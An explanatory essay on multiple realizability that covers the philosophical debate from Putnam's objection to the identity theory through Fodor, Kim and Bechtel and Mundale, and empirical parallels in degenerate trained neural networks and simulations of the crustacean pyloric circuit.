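# Multiple realizability and convergent solutions in brains and neural networks

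## What does it mean for two systems to do the same thing in different ways?

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different kinds of physical mechanism can produce the same kind of state or function, particularly a mental one. Realization is the relation between a state or function and the mechanism that produces it in a given system. Philosophers of mind have debated the thesis since the 1960s, often using the example of pain, which a human and an octopus might share although their brains have little in common.

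Researchers can also study the thesis empirically. Neurobiologists who study the pyloric rhythm, the repeating three-phase firing pattern that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, find that circuits with quite different cells and synapses can produce it. Similarly, people who train artificial neural networks find that two networks can reach the same score on a task but work differently inside. Researchers can at least partly determine by measurement how often this happens, how big the differences are, and what pushes separate systems towards one solution. But they first have to define "the same thing" and "a different way".

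### Behaviour, mechanism and solution space

A system's behaviour is which outputs follow which inputs. Its mechanism is whatever inside the system produces that behaviour. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, describe a mechanism by its parts, the operations those parts perform, and the way the whole is organized. In a brain, the parts might be neurons and the operations excitation and inhibition. The organization can stay the same while the parts change. Bechtel and Shagrir's example is a pair of components that inhibit each other. In models of gene regulation, such a pair can work as a switch over a broad range of settings. The switch needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped far lower. This behaviour depends much more on the mutual inhibition than on what the components are made of.

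Most of what follows needs only a smaller example, a machine made of two multipliers in a row. The first multiplies an input x by w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is w₂w₁x. The machine's task is to output 6x. It can do this with weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, 0.5 and 12, or −2 and −3.

The weights are this machine's parameters, the quantities that can be adjusted. The problem space is the task together with the fixed conditions that any solution must meet. Here the task is to take in a number and put out six times that number, and the fixed condition is that the machine has two multipliers in series and no other parts. The solution space is the set of all parameter settings that solve the task to a stated standard, here every pair of weights whose product is 6. On a graph with w₁ along one axis and w₂ along the other, those pairs form a curve. If an error of one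 per cent is acceptable, the curve thickens into a band, since any product between 5.94 and 6.06 will pass. If the multipliers come only in positive whole numbers, four solutions remain. So the number of solutions depends on the standard and the available parts as much as on the task, and a claim that a task has "many solutions" means little until someone has stated both.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study what is in effect the same machine with lists of numbers in place of single ones. A matrix (a table) of weights W₁ turns the input x into activity in a hidden layer, and a second matrix W₂ turns that activity into the output, W₂W₁x. If Q is any matrix that has an inverse, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. Going from weights 2 and 3 to weights 1 and 6 is the case where Q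 is one half. There are other solutions too. If the training data never vary in some direction of the input, the weights that read that direction can take any value without changing performance on those data.

### Four levels at which systems can agree or differ

We can compare two systems by their parameters, internal activity, algorithm or behaviour. Parameters are a system's settings. Internal activity is what goes on inside the system while it works on an input, which means voltages in a brain and numbers in a network. The pattern with which a network responds to an input is its representation of that input. The algorithm is the sequence of steps from input to output, described without reference to the particular parts that carry them out.

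The two versions of the 6x machine share their behaviour and their algorithm, which is to multiply twice, but their parameters differ. Their internal activity also differs in scale. Given an input of 5, the machine with weights 2 and 3 passes 10 between its multipliers, while the machine with weights 1 and 6 passes 5. Because the first number is always twice the second, much as a length in inches is always twelve times that length in feet, it is reasonable to ignore this difference and say that the machines differ only in their parameters. Deciding what to ignore gets harder with more hidden units. A matrix Q can stretch the hidden activity in one direction and squash it in another, so that two inputs that used to evoke similar patterns no longer do. Braun and colleagues give an extreme example. They train a network on a task in which items have places in a hierarchy, then choose weights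 for which the hidden responses to the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still gives the correct outputs, but hardly anyone would dismiss that difference in hidden activity as a change of units.

Algorithms can differ too. Suppose two people add 38 and 27. One works in columns, adding 8 and 7 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 65. The other counts up 27 steps from 38 (39, 40, 41 and so on) and also reaches 65. No rescaling turns one procedure into the other, because the intermediate results differ in kind and in number, from a couple in the first to more than two dozen in the second. An observer could also tell the procedures apart by their typical errors and step counts. Someone who forgets to carry gets 55, whereas someone who loses count is more likely to get 64 or 66. If the second number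 were 54 instead of 27, the counter would need twice as many steps, while the column adder would still have two columns.

The best-known scheme of this sort comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who explained it with a supermarket cash register. The top, computational level describes what the device does and why. The cash register adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together those conditions define addition. The middle level describes how the device represents numbers (Arabic numerals, binary, Roman) and which algorithm it applies to them. Marr noted that several algorithms are often possible for the same representation. The bottom level is the physical device. A child who adds from right to left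 and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, with neurons in place of wires and transistors.

Marr's three levels do not exactly match the four used here. Behaviour covers the "what" of his top level but not the "why". Algorithm is his middle level, and parameters belong to the bottom one. Internal activity falls between those two, because it is physical but is also where a representation has to show up if the system has one. Marr did not always use three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had four, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that these are levels of analysis and not of size. An algorithm is another description of the same system, not a larger object with neurons as its parts.

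Marr called the levels coupled, "but only loosely". Leaving aside random noise, two networks with identical wiring and weights, given the same input from the same starting state, must match in everything else. The reverse does not hold, as both examples show. Internal activity can also match while behaviour differs. A machine that multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 3 produces the same intermediate value, 2x, as one that multiplies by 2 and then by 5, but the first outputs 6x and the second 10x.

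### What the parameters are in neurons and in trained networks

A neuron holds a voltage across its membrane, with the inside at rest about 70 millivolts below the outside. Channels in the membrane let particular ions through, and this flow is an electrical current, I = g(V − E), where V is the membrane voltage, E is the voltage at which that current would stop, and g is the conductance, or how readily the membrane passes that current. Many conductances change with the voltage, which is why neurons fire. When an input pushes V high enough, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, which raises V further and opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond those channels shut, slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out and the voltage drops again. This spike is the standard example of a cell-sized event produced by interactions between much smaller parts, and *Degeneracy in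 hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (Rathour and Narayanan, 2019) uses it that way. When the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, it typically triggers the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and makes that cell either more or less likely to fire. The parameters of a neural circuit are therefore the strengths of its synapses and the maximum conductance of each channel type in each cell, which depends on how many of those channels the cell has.

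An artificial neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results, and usually pass the sum through a fixed curve. The units between input and output are called hidden units. Training sets the weights, starting from random values determined by a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different starting point. The training program runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (often the average squared difference). It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times.

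Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another, so activity at each moment depends on activity a moment earlier. For each task they train 50 networks with 128 hidden units each, giving every network 16,384 weights among the hidden units alone. The starting weights are random numbers between roughly −0.09 and 0.09. They train each network until its error falls below a threshold, and then for three more passes. One task requires the network to remember the last nonzero signal on each of several input channels, and its threshold is an average squared error of 0.001. That threshold is the "stated standard" in the definition of a solution space.

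In this set-up the loss depends only on the outputs, so any weights that give the right outputs are equally good. Different runs do reach different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions from networks with identical training settings. But training can still favour some solutions over others. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a model in which a network must recall a stimulus. Minimising the size of the weights puts the memory along a single direction of activity, while minimising the activity spreads it over many directions. Both kinds of network can do the task, but ordinary training tends towards the simple, single-direction kind. Finding that trained networks all look alike is therefore weak evidence that the task has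 only one solution.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists call the many-to-one relation between structure and function degeneracy. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In redundancy, by contrast, the elements are identical. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundancy, and an empty fuel tank stops both engines. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, and the oars still work when there is no wind. Like sails and oars, degenerate elements are not interchangeable in every situation, and they may do the same job in one context and different jobs in another.

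Some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, show resonance, meaning that they respond most strongly to inputs at a certain frequency. Rathour and Narayanan describe several types of channel that can produce resonance, including HCN channels and a type of calcium channel. A cell with enough of both loses its resonance only when both are gone. Rathour and Narayanan insist that one must first specify which function is supposed to stay the same. If the function is to resonate at all, either channel is enough. If it is to resonate at one exact frequency and strength, fewer combinations of channels will presumably work. They also object to the common inference that a system had no degeneracy if an animal loses some ability when a gene is knocked out. Animals differ in their components, so the same deletion can affect one animal more than another, and a system that can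 produce a function in many ways will not necessarily recover it after every injury.

Edelman and Gally applied "degeneracy" to elements, but the word now also covers whole systems compared with one another. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) calls trained networks degenerate because training on the same task with the same loss produced several internal structures across runs. This use stretches the definition slightly and again raises the question of whether weights of 2 and 3 are "structurally different" from weights of 1 and 6, or are the same structure with different parameter values.

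### Why "the same mechanism?" needs a level

We can't say whether two systems work the same way until we specify a level of description. The child and the cash register run the same algorithm on different parts, while the column adder and the counter run different algorithms on parts that are the same at the level of gross anatomy. For either pair, it is defensible to say that they share a mechanism or that they don't. Two researchers can disagree for years about whether two systems "work the same way" while one is comparing connections and the other activity.

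Naming the level mostly settles the question, but one also has to say which differences to disregard. The hidden units of a network have no natural order. Renumbering 128 of them makes the table of weights look entirely different but leaves the network the same, and there are more than 10²¹⁵ ways to number them. Huang and colleagues therefore look for the numbering that brings two networks closest together before they measure how far apart the weights are. When comparing behaviour, one similarly has to specify the range of inputs over which two systems behave alike. All the networks in that study had passed the same test in training, so the researchers looked for differences in behaviour by giving them longer trials, twice the length in most tasks.

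Which level of description to choose depends on what one wants to know. To predict how a drug that blocks one kind of potassium channel will affect a circuit, one needs the conductances, and even a perfect account of the algorithm will not help much. Conductances will not help much in predicting how long someone will take to add 38 and 54, because that requires knowing the algorithm the person uses.

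## Why did philosophers hold that one mental state can have many physical bases?

In the late 1950s several philosophers argued that to be in pain is to have a brain in a certain physical state, much as to be hot is to have fast-moving molecules. This view is called the identity theory of mind. Place (1969) lists its primary sources as his own 1956 paper, one by Herbert Feigl from 1958 and one by J. J. C. Smart from 1959. The usual example of the brain state is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre that carries pain signals, though the argument doesn't depend on that detail.

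The identity theory is about types of state, as distinct from tokens, which are individual instances of a type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the distinction with the string "1 1 2", which contains three tokens but only two types of numeral. Similarly, two people with a headache have two tokens of one type of pain. Identity theorists held that all token pains are physical events of one type. This is a stronger claim than that every token pain is some physical event or other, because those events could be of different physical types.

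### Putnam's objection

Hilary Putnam attacked that view in 1967, in a paper best known from its reprint as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He rejected the quick refutations then in circulation. One was that pain can't be a brain state because people know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. Putnam replied that the same reasoning would show that temperature can't be molecular energy, because people know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. Two different concepts can refer to the same thing. So he treated "pain is a brain state" as an empirical hypothesis, and argued that it was probably false.

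To support the hypothesis, identity theorists have to find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. It must be a possible state of the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses (Putnam thought that octopuses certainly feel pain), and of any extraterrestrial that can feel pain. Putnam granted that such a state might have evolved. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so perhaps pain also evolved to have the same physical basis everywhere. He called this hypothesis ambitious, and it is more so because identity theorists wanted to cover every psychological state, not only pain. If mammals and octopuses share even one psychological state, such as hunger, that has a different physical basis in each, the theory is false.

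The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out in roughly this form:

1. Different physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is close to a point of logic, because if hunger were identical to both state A and state B, then A and B would be the same state. Premise 1 could be false, but Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some state like hunger would turn out to have different physical bases in different animals.

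An obvious reply is to count "state A or state B" as one physical state and identify hunger with that. Putnam dismissed this reply in a sentence as ad hoc, but it proved hard to rule out, and a good part of the later debate is about it.

### Functionalism

If pains do not share a physical type, something else must make them all pains. Putnam proposed an early version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. On this view, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and leads to things like crying out, nursing the injured part, and wanting the feeling to stop.

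Putnam took his model from the theory of computation. A machine table lists a machine's output and next state for each combination of current state and input. A coin-operated turnstile needs only two states. In state 1, a push has no effect, and a coin puts the turnstile into state 2. In state 2, a push turns the arm and returns the turnstile to state 1, while a coin has no effect. We would call these states "locked" and "unlocked". The table doesn't specify a mechanism, so a turnstile with a steel catch satisfies it as well as one with an electromagnet.

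Putnam's version for organisms replaces fixed transitions with probabilistic ones, and coins and arms with sense organs and muscles. A creature capable of pain must have something like preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors for bodily damage whose signals it strongly prefers not to receive. Putnam added that no part of the creature may have this kind of organization by itself, so that a swarm of bees does not count as a single creature in pain.

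Multiple realizability supports functionalism only indirectly, by counting against a rival theory and by making functional states attractive, since differently built creatures can share them. Putnam also argued for functionalism from the way we identify mental states. We call an animal thirsty if it seeks water and stops once it has drunk, so any animals we call thirsty will already have roughly similar functional organization. He admitted that this similarity is partly an artifact of how we identify the states. That admission matters because "thirst" might then group together animals that have little in common beyond drinking.

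Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave the empirical case in more detail. They began with brain plasticity, citing the psychologist Karl Lashley's view that many different brain structures can serve the same psychological function. They allowed that people might dispute how general this is, but pointed to right-handed people whose language functions developed in the right hemisphere after early brain injury. They then appealed to convergent evolution, in which distantly related species that face the same problem often evolve similar traits with different physiological bases. This may be as true of minds as of bodies and behaviour. Finally, they argued that if machines could have psychological states, someone could presumably build one that matched an organism psychologically but not physically.

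None of these arguments is decisive. When language develops in the right hemisphere instead of the left, its location changes, but the right hemisphere may use the same kinds of cells connected in the same way. Convergent evolution can also be evidence against multiple realizability, because a pressure that makes two species behave alike may also give them similar organs, as in Putnam's example of the eye. The machine example supports multiple realizability only if one already accepts that a machine could be in pain.

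Block and Fodor also criticized the machine-table version of functionalism, on which two machine states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states with the same probabilities. If one person who stubs a toe most often exclaims "damn" and another "darn", their pains count as different types. Any state that leads to one of these pains must then also differ between the two people, and so must any state that leads to that one. If every state leads eventually to every other, two people who differ in one state have no states in common. Block and Fodor concluded that psychological states don't correspond one-to-one with the rows of a machine table. This doesn't rule out functionalism in the broad sense, on which only a state's relations to inputs, outputs and other states determine its type. But they also raised the possibility that a state might have all the right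 relations and feel like nothing, which would threaten even the broad version.

### Fodor on laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned a point about pain into one about the sciences in general. His target was reductionism, the view that the laws of psychology, economics and every other "special" science should eventually follow from the laws of physics. Suppose psychology has a law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce it, one needs two bridge laws, which connect the vocabularies of the two sciences, and one physical law:

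- S₁ occurs if and only if P₁ occurs.
- S₂ occurs if and only if P₂ occurs.
- P₁ brings about P₂.

The psychological law follows from these three. But P₁ and P₂ have to be physical kinds, which for Fodor roughly means the sort of properties that appear in physical laws.

His example of a law that can't meet this condition is Gresham's law in economics, usually put as "bad money drives out good". The law concerns monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of alternatives, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃ …". Since a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones, the list would also need to include every form of money that anyone could ever use.

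Fodor denied that a list of alternative physical bases is a physical kind or that a generalization about it is a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. But hardly anyone would also call it a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

He suspected that the same is true of psychology. The nervous system may reach one psychological end by many neurological means, and there might be automata that fit psychological laws without having neurons. Every psychological event could then be a physical event even if the laws of psychology did not reduce to physical laws. This would also explain why psychological laws have exceptions. Some physical state on the list for S₁ may have no lawful connection to any state on the list for S₂. Whenever S₁ takes that form, the psychological law fails,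 although no physical law does.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an everyday example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A record of this caller's neurons and muscles would show how one way of learning the number and one way of noticing the crash led to one set of finger movements. Another caller might differ in all three, and the prediction would still be right.

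Fodor said in 1974 that the question was empirical, and he did not claim to have proved any of this. He said there were firm data for only the roughest correspondences between types of psychological state and types of neurological state.

### Identities restricted to a species

David Lewis had already replied to Putnam in a 1969 review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the argument to a lottery puzzle. The statements "there is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until one adds that there is one winner per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Pain can likewise have one physical basis per kind of nervous system, C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs.

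Other philosophers supported Lewis with the case of temperature, which is a textbook example of successful reduction even though its physical basis varies. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate around fixed positions, it is the mean of their maximal kinetic energy. Its basis is different again in a plasma, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules.

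Lewis's reply keeps identities between mental and physical states but gives up the claim that one identity holds for all creatures. The philosopher Ned Block objected that this leaves out what he took to be the main question, which is what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Brains also differ between people, and one brain changes with development and injury, so the domain of an identity may have to shrink from a species to one individual at a given time. Such an identity could be true, but it would be useless for predicting anyone else's behaviour.

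### Kim's dilemma

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted multiple realizability for the sake of argument and used it against Fodor. He considered a list of all the physical states that realize pain, with one for humans, one for reptiles and one for Martians. Fodor holds that this list is too mixed to appear in laws. But if functionalists are right, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the listed states. Kim argued that if being mixed disqualifies the list, it disqualifies pain too, and there are no laws about pain as such. If pain does appear in laws, Fodor has to explain why the list can't, and without that explanation his argument against reduction fails.

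Kim favoured the conclusion that there are no laws about pain as such, and he argued for it with the example of jade. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose geologists find that millions of jade samples are all green, then discover that every sample was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the colour of nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore lacks what philosophers call projectibility, which a generalization has when its observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones.

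Any kind can be described using "or", since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim answered this objection by arguing that African and other emeralds are alike in the ways that matter, unlike jadeite and nephrite, so the "or" is not a problem in itself.

If experiments confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans, this would be true because of how human brains work. Kim saw no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work differently. He added the principle that a pain realized by a physical state on some occasion has exactly the causal powers of that state. It follows that differently realized pains are different causal kinds, and that psychology splits into human psychology, reptile psychology and so on, each of which reduces "locally" to the physiology of its own creatures. All pains still satisfy the same functional description, but for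 Kim that might show only that we have one concept of pain, not that a single property in the world corresponds to it.

Fodor started a reply in his 1974 paper, where he claimed that physical similarity is often irrelevant to whether a generalization in a special science is well confirmed. Kim wanted to know how that could be so, and the 6x machine suggests an answer for some cases. Someone who has tested only machines with weights of 2 and 3 finds that doubling the input doubles the output. They can safely extend this finding to machines with weights of 1 and 6, because a pair of weights that behaved otherwise would not be in the solution space, but they can't safely extend the finding that an input of 5 sends 10 from one multiplier to the other. So observations can carry over between physically different systems when a designer, natural selection or a training procedure has selected those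 systems for what they do.

Kim could answer that this only recovers what was used to select the cases. That seems right if anxiety after random pain is part of the definition of pain, since finding it in Martians would then be no discovery. If it isn't part of the definition, whether Martians show it depends on whether the pressures that produced their pain also tend to produce that sort of anxiety, which we can't learn by analyzing the word "or".

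### Mental states described coarsely, brain states finely

Lewis and Kim granted premise 1 and disputed what follows from it. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, disputed the premise itself. They complained that a "brain state" in Putnam's physical-chemical sense is something of a philosopher's fiction. Neuroscientists work with activity in a part of the brain, and they use both function and comparison between species to decide what the parts are. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of 47 areas in the human brain is still in use. He drew on 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave matching areas the same numbers. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual processing areas in the macaque monkey, on the assumption that the findings would apply to humans. Brain imaging studies commonly average over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale argued that no pattern would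 remain after averaging if people's brains worked in very different ways.

Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realizability had seemed so obvious because philosophers described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They counted a human and an octopus as both being hungry, but hardly any two brains as alike. When both are described coarsely, the two animals share one kind of mental state and one kind of brain activity. Describing both finely reveals differences in their hunger as well as their brains, since humans and octopuses seek different foods in different ways. In their longer paper, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), they also criticize philosophers for ignoring the purposes for which scientists classify brain and psychological states.

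The objection weakens arguments that rely on casual examples. Putnam's hungry octopus establishes little until someone specifies how similar its hunger is to ours and how different the mechanisms are. But the evidence from neuroscience has a gap, because Brodmann's species, macaques and people are all mammals. In *Testing Multiple Realizability*, Sungsu Kim (2002) argued that Bechtel and Mundale had chosen the wrong kind of evidence. Their cases are homologous structures, which different species inherit from a common ancestor, so related species can be expected to use them for the same job. For Kim, the relevant cases are homoplasious traits, which resemble each other but were not inherited from a common ancestor.

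Matching the grain doesn't always remove the many-to-one relation. The versions of the 6x machine give exactly the same output, so no finer description of their behaviour will separate them. Bechtel and Mundale could fairly call them one mechanism at different settings, though. It also isn't clear what "the same grain" would mean for descriptions of hunger and of neurons, which have no common scale.

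### Possible and actual cases

The word "realizability" covers both the claim that different mechanisms could produce the same mental state and the claim that they do so in creatures that exist. The philosopher Carrie Figdor reserves "multiple realization" for the second claim. The distinction matters because different arguments in this debate depend on different claims.

Defenders of the original identity theory held that pain and a particular brain state go together as a matter of natural law. A physically possible creature that had pain without that brain state would refute them, even if no such creature exists. But it is hard to know whether such a creature is possible. A silicon robot with the right functional organization would be in pain if functionalism is true, but an argument for functionalism can't assume that. Someone who thinks the robot would feel nothing has no reason to accept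 it as a counterexample.

Whether existing creatures realize the same mental state in different ways matters for how scientists study the mind. If human brains realize memory or hunger in many ways, a psychologist who ignores neurons may miss little, but a neuroscientist who generalizes from a few brains may go badly wrong. Thought experiments about Martians cannot establish that human brains vary in this way, yet Figdor observes that intuition and analogy remain a main support for multiple realization in existing creatures. Better support would require two systems that share a state or function under a stated description, measurements of what happens inside each, and a criterion for when two mechanisms differ in kind. Shapiro, Polger, Aizawa and Gillett have each tried to supply such a criterion.

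## How can circuits with different parameters produce the same rhythm?

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers know which of its cells connect to which, and its output is regular enough to measure in every animal. This makes it a good system for studying what two circuits that produce the same rhythm must have in common internally.

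### The pyloric circuit

In each cycle of the pyloric rhythm, three groups of cells take turns firing bursts of spikes. The pacemaker group, made up of one anterior burster neuron (AB) and two pyloric dilator neurons (PD), fires first. Electrical junctions link these three neurons so that they burst together. The single lateral pyloric neuron (LP) fires next, followed by five to eight pyloric neurons (PY). In recordings from 99 lobsters, the cycle took about 1.5 seconds on average. LP started about 0.8 seconds after PD, and PY about 1.1 seconds after PD.

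The pyloric circuit's beat comes from its pacemaker group. According to *A small systems approach to motor pattern generation*, the circuit has a neuron that oscillates by itself, provided that certain neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave) are present. In the circuit for chewing, by contrast, the rhythm emerges from the connections and membrane properties of the cells together.

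Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, but LP and PY still fire because they rebound from inhibition. The pacemaker's burst lowers their voltage, and when the burst ends, their voltage overshoots and they fire a burst of their own. The rebound comes partly from a type of channel that opens at low voltage and lets positive ions in. The inhibition outweighs this inward current at first, but once the inhibition stops, the current drives the voltage up.

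LP rebounds before PY largely because its inhibition fades faster. Synapses are usually modelled with the formula for a membrane current, g(V − E), multiplied by a number s that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Here g is the strength of the synapse. In one standard set of values, s decays after a burst with a time constant of 40 milliseconds at AB's fast synapses and 100 milliseconds at PD's slow ones. After 100 milliseconds, about 8 per cent of the fast inhibition remains and about 37 per cent of the slow. LP receives mostly fast inhibition and PY mostly slow, so LP fires first. When PY fires, it inhibits LP and helps to end LP's burst. Then the pacemaker bursts again and silences both.

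Different parameters might give the same timing. For example, a PY cell whose own channels make it rebound early could still fire on time if the slow synapse onto it were stronger.

### Single neurons and the failure of averages

Before researchers varied whole circuits, Goldman, Golowasch and colleagues (2001) varied a single model neuron in *Global Structure, Robustness, and Modulation of Neuronal Models*. They changed its five maximal conductances and recorded whether it stayed silent, fired steadily or fired in bursts. They wanted to explain how neurons can tolerate many internal changes yet respond strongly to neuromodulators, and they found that the model likewise tolerated some conductance changes and responded strongly to others. They also reproduced some of the results in living stomatogastric neurons with the dynamic clamp, a device that injects the current an extra conductance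 would produce.

Averaging a neuron's conductances across several animals can produce a model that behaves unlike the neuron in any of them. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed this with simulated data in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They gave 2,000 model neurons random values for five conductances. The 164 model neurons that fired one spike at the top of each slow wave of voltage stood in for recordings of the same neuron in different animals. A model neuron with the average conductances of these 164 fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

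The 6x machine shows why averaging can fail. Weights of 1 and 6 solve its task, and so do weights of 6 and 1, but their average, 3.5 and 3.5, gives 12.25x. The solutions lie on a curve, and the midpoint between two points on a curve is generally not on it. Averaging two nearby solutions gives a result close to 6x, but averaging 2 and 3 with −2 and −3 gives a machine that always outputs zero.

The neuron fires a second spike only if it has enough sodium conductance to start that spike and enough of one potassium conductance to bring the voltage down after the first. A cell that is short of either fires only once. One of the successful cells had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, in millisiemens per square centimetre, and another had 50 and 100. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the successful cells form an L. Their average, 283 and 38, falls between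 the arms of the L, where cells have enough of both conductances to fire again.

Adding error bars to the average does not solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more neurons from points within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for the correlations between conductances, and only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst. Histograms of each conductance did not reveal the problem either, since they showed only that low values were common. The L-shaped pattern appears only when the sodium and potassium conductances of each cell are plotted together, so an experimenter who measures sodium in one group of animals and potassium in another cannot discover it. Averaging did work for the cells that fired two or more spikes per burst, where it gave a model with the right number of spikes.

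### Twenty million model circuits

Eve Marder had worked on both single-neuron studies, and in 2004 she, Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher extended this approach to the whole pyloric circuit. Their model has three cells: one for the pacemaker neurons AB and PD together, one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons. Seven synapses connect them. The pacemaker has a fast and a slow synapse onto each of the other two cells. LP inhibits the pacemaker and PY, and PY inhibits LP.

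Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. A synapse set to 0 is absent, while one set to 100 nS is strong enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage for as long as the input lasts. Prinz, Bucher and Marder picked five pacemakers, five LP neurons and six PY neurons from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million simulated neurons. Multiplying the 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths by the 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells gives 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating them all took several months.

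Most of the circuits failed. In some, LP fired without pause while the other cells stayed silent. In others, the bursts were irregular, or PY burst only in every second cycle. Some produced three phases in the wrong order, with PY before LP. Two of these had strong slow inhibition onto LP and weak slow inhibition onto PY, the reverse of the arrangement that lets LP escape first. But for many circuits, the settings did not obviously explain the output. Circuits with identical synapses could produce quite different rhythms because their cells differed.

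Prinz, Bucher and Marder applied two standards. They called a circuit "pyloric-like" if the pacemaker stopped before LP started, and LP both started and stopped before PY did. Of all the circuits, 4,047,375 (20 per cent) met this standard. The stricter standard required a circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the 99 lobsters' average on 15 measures of the rhythm, including the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. The cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) met the stricter standard.

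All 150 combinations of cells appear among those 452,516 successful circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits and never exceeded 30 nS. A likely reason is that in lobsters PY starts firing, on average, about 0.06 seconds before LP stops, and strong inhibition from LP would keep PY silent during that overlap.

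The lobsters' range extended two standard deviations either side of the average, so it included visibly different rhythms. To compare more similar rhythms, Prinz, Bucher and Marder chose three successful circuits, with short, medium and long cycles. For each, they collected all the successful circuits that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every one of the 15 measures. They found 534 matches for the short cycle, 633 for the medium and 207 for the long. Every LP and PY model appeared in these groups, and most synapses still ranged from absent or nearly absent to very strong. The pacemakers varied less, and each group contained a different subset of them, because the pacemaker's own period largely sets the period of the circuit.

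### What the simulations held fixed

These results depend on a narrow problem space. The target rhythm was fixed, and every circuit had the same three kinds of cell and the same seven possible synapses, all inhibitory. The channels opened and closed by the same rules in every cell, and the cells differed only in how much of each conductance they had. Prinz, Bucher and Marder also chose cells that suited their roles in the circuit. Each pacemaker could burst alone with a period between 1.46 and 1.64 seconds, and each LP model rebounded from a weak test input sooner than any PY model did.

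So the search could find many settings of only one design. It could not find a circuit with excitatory synapses, or one with no pacemaker cell, because nobody had simulated such circuits. The successful circuits use fairly similar algorithms, in which a pacemaker inhibits two followers that recover at different speeds. Bechtel and Mundale could reply, as they could about the 6x machine, that these are one mechanism at different settings. That reply is a little harder to defend for the successful circuits in which some synapse had a strength of zero, since these lack a part that others have.

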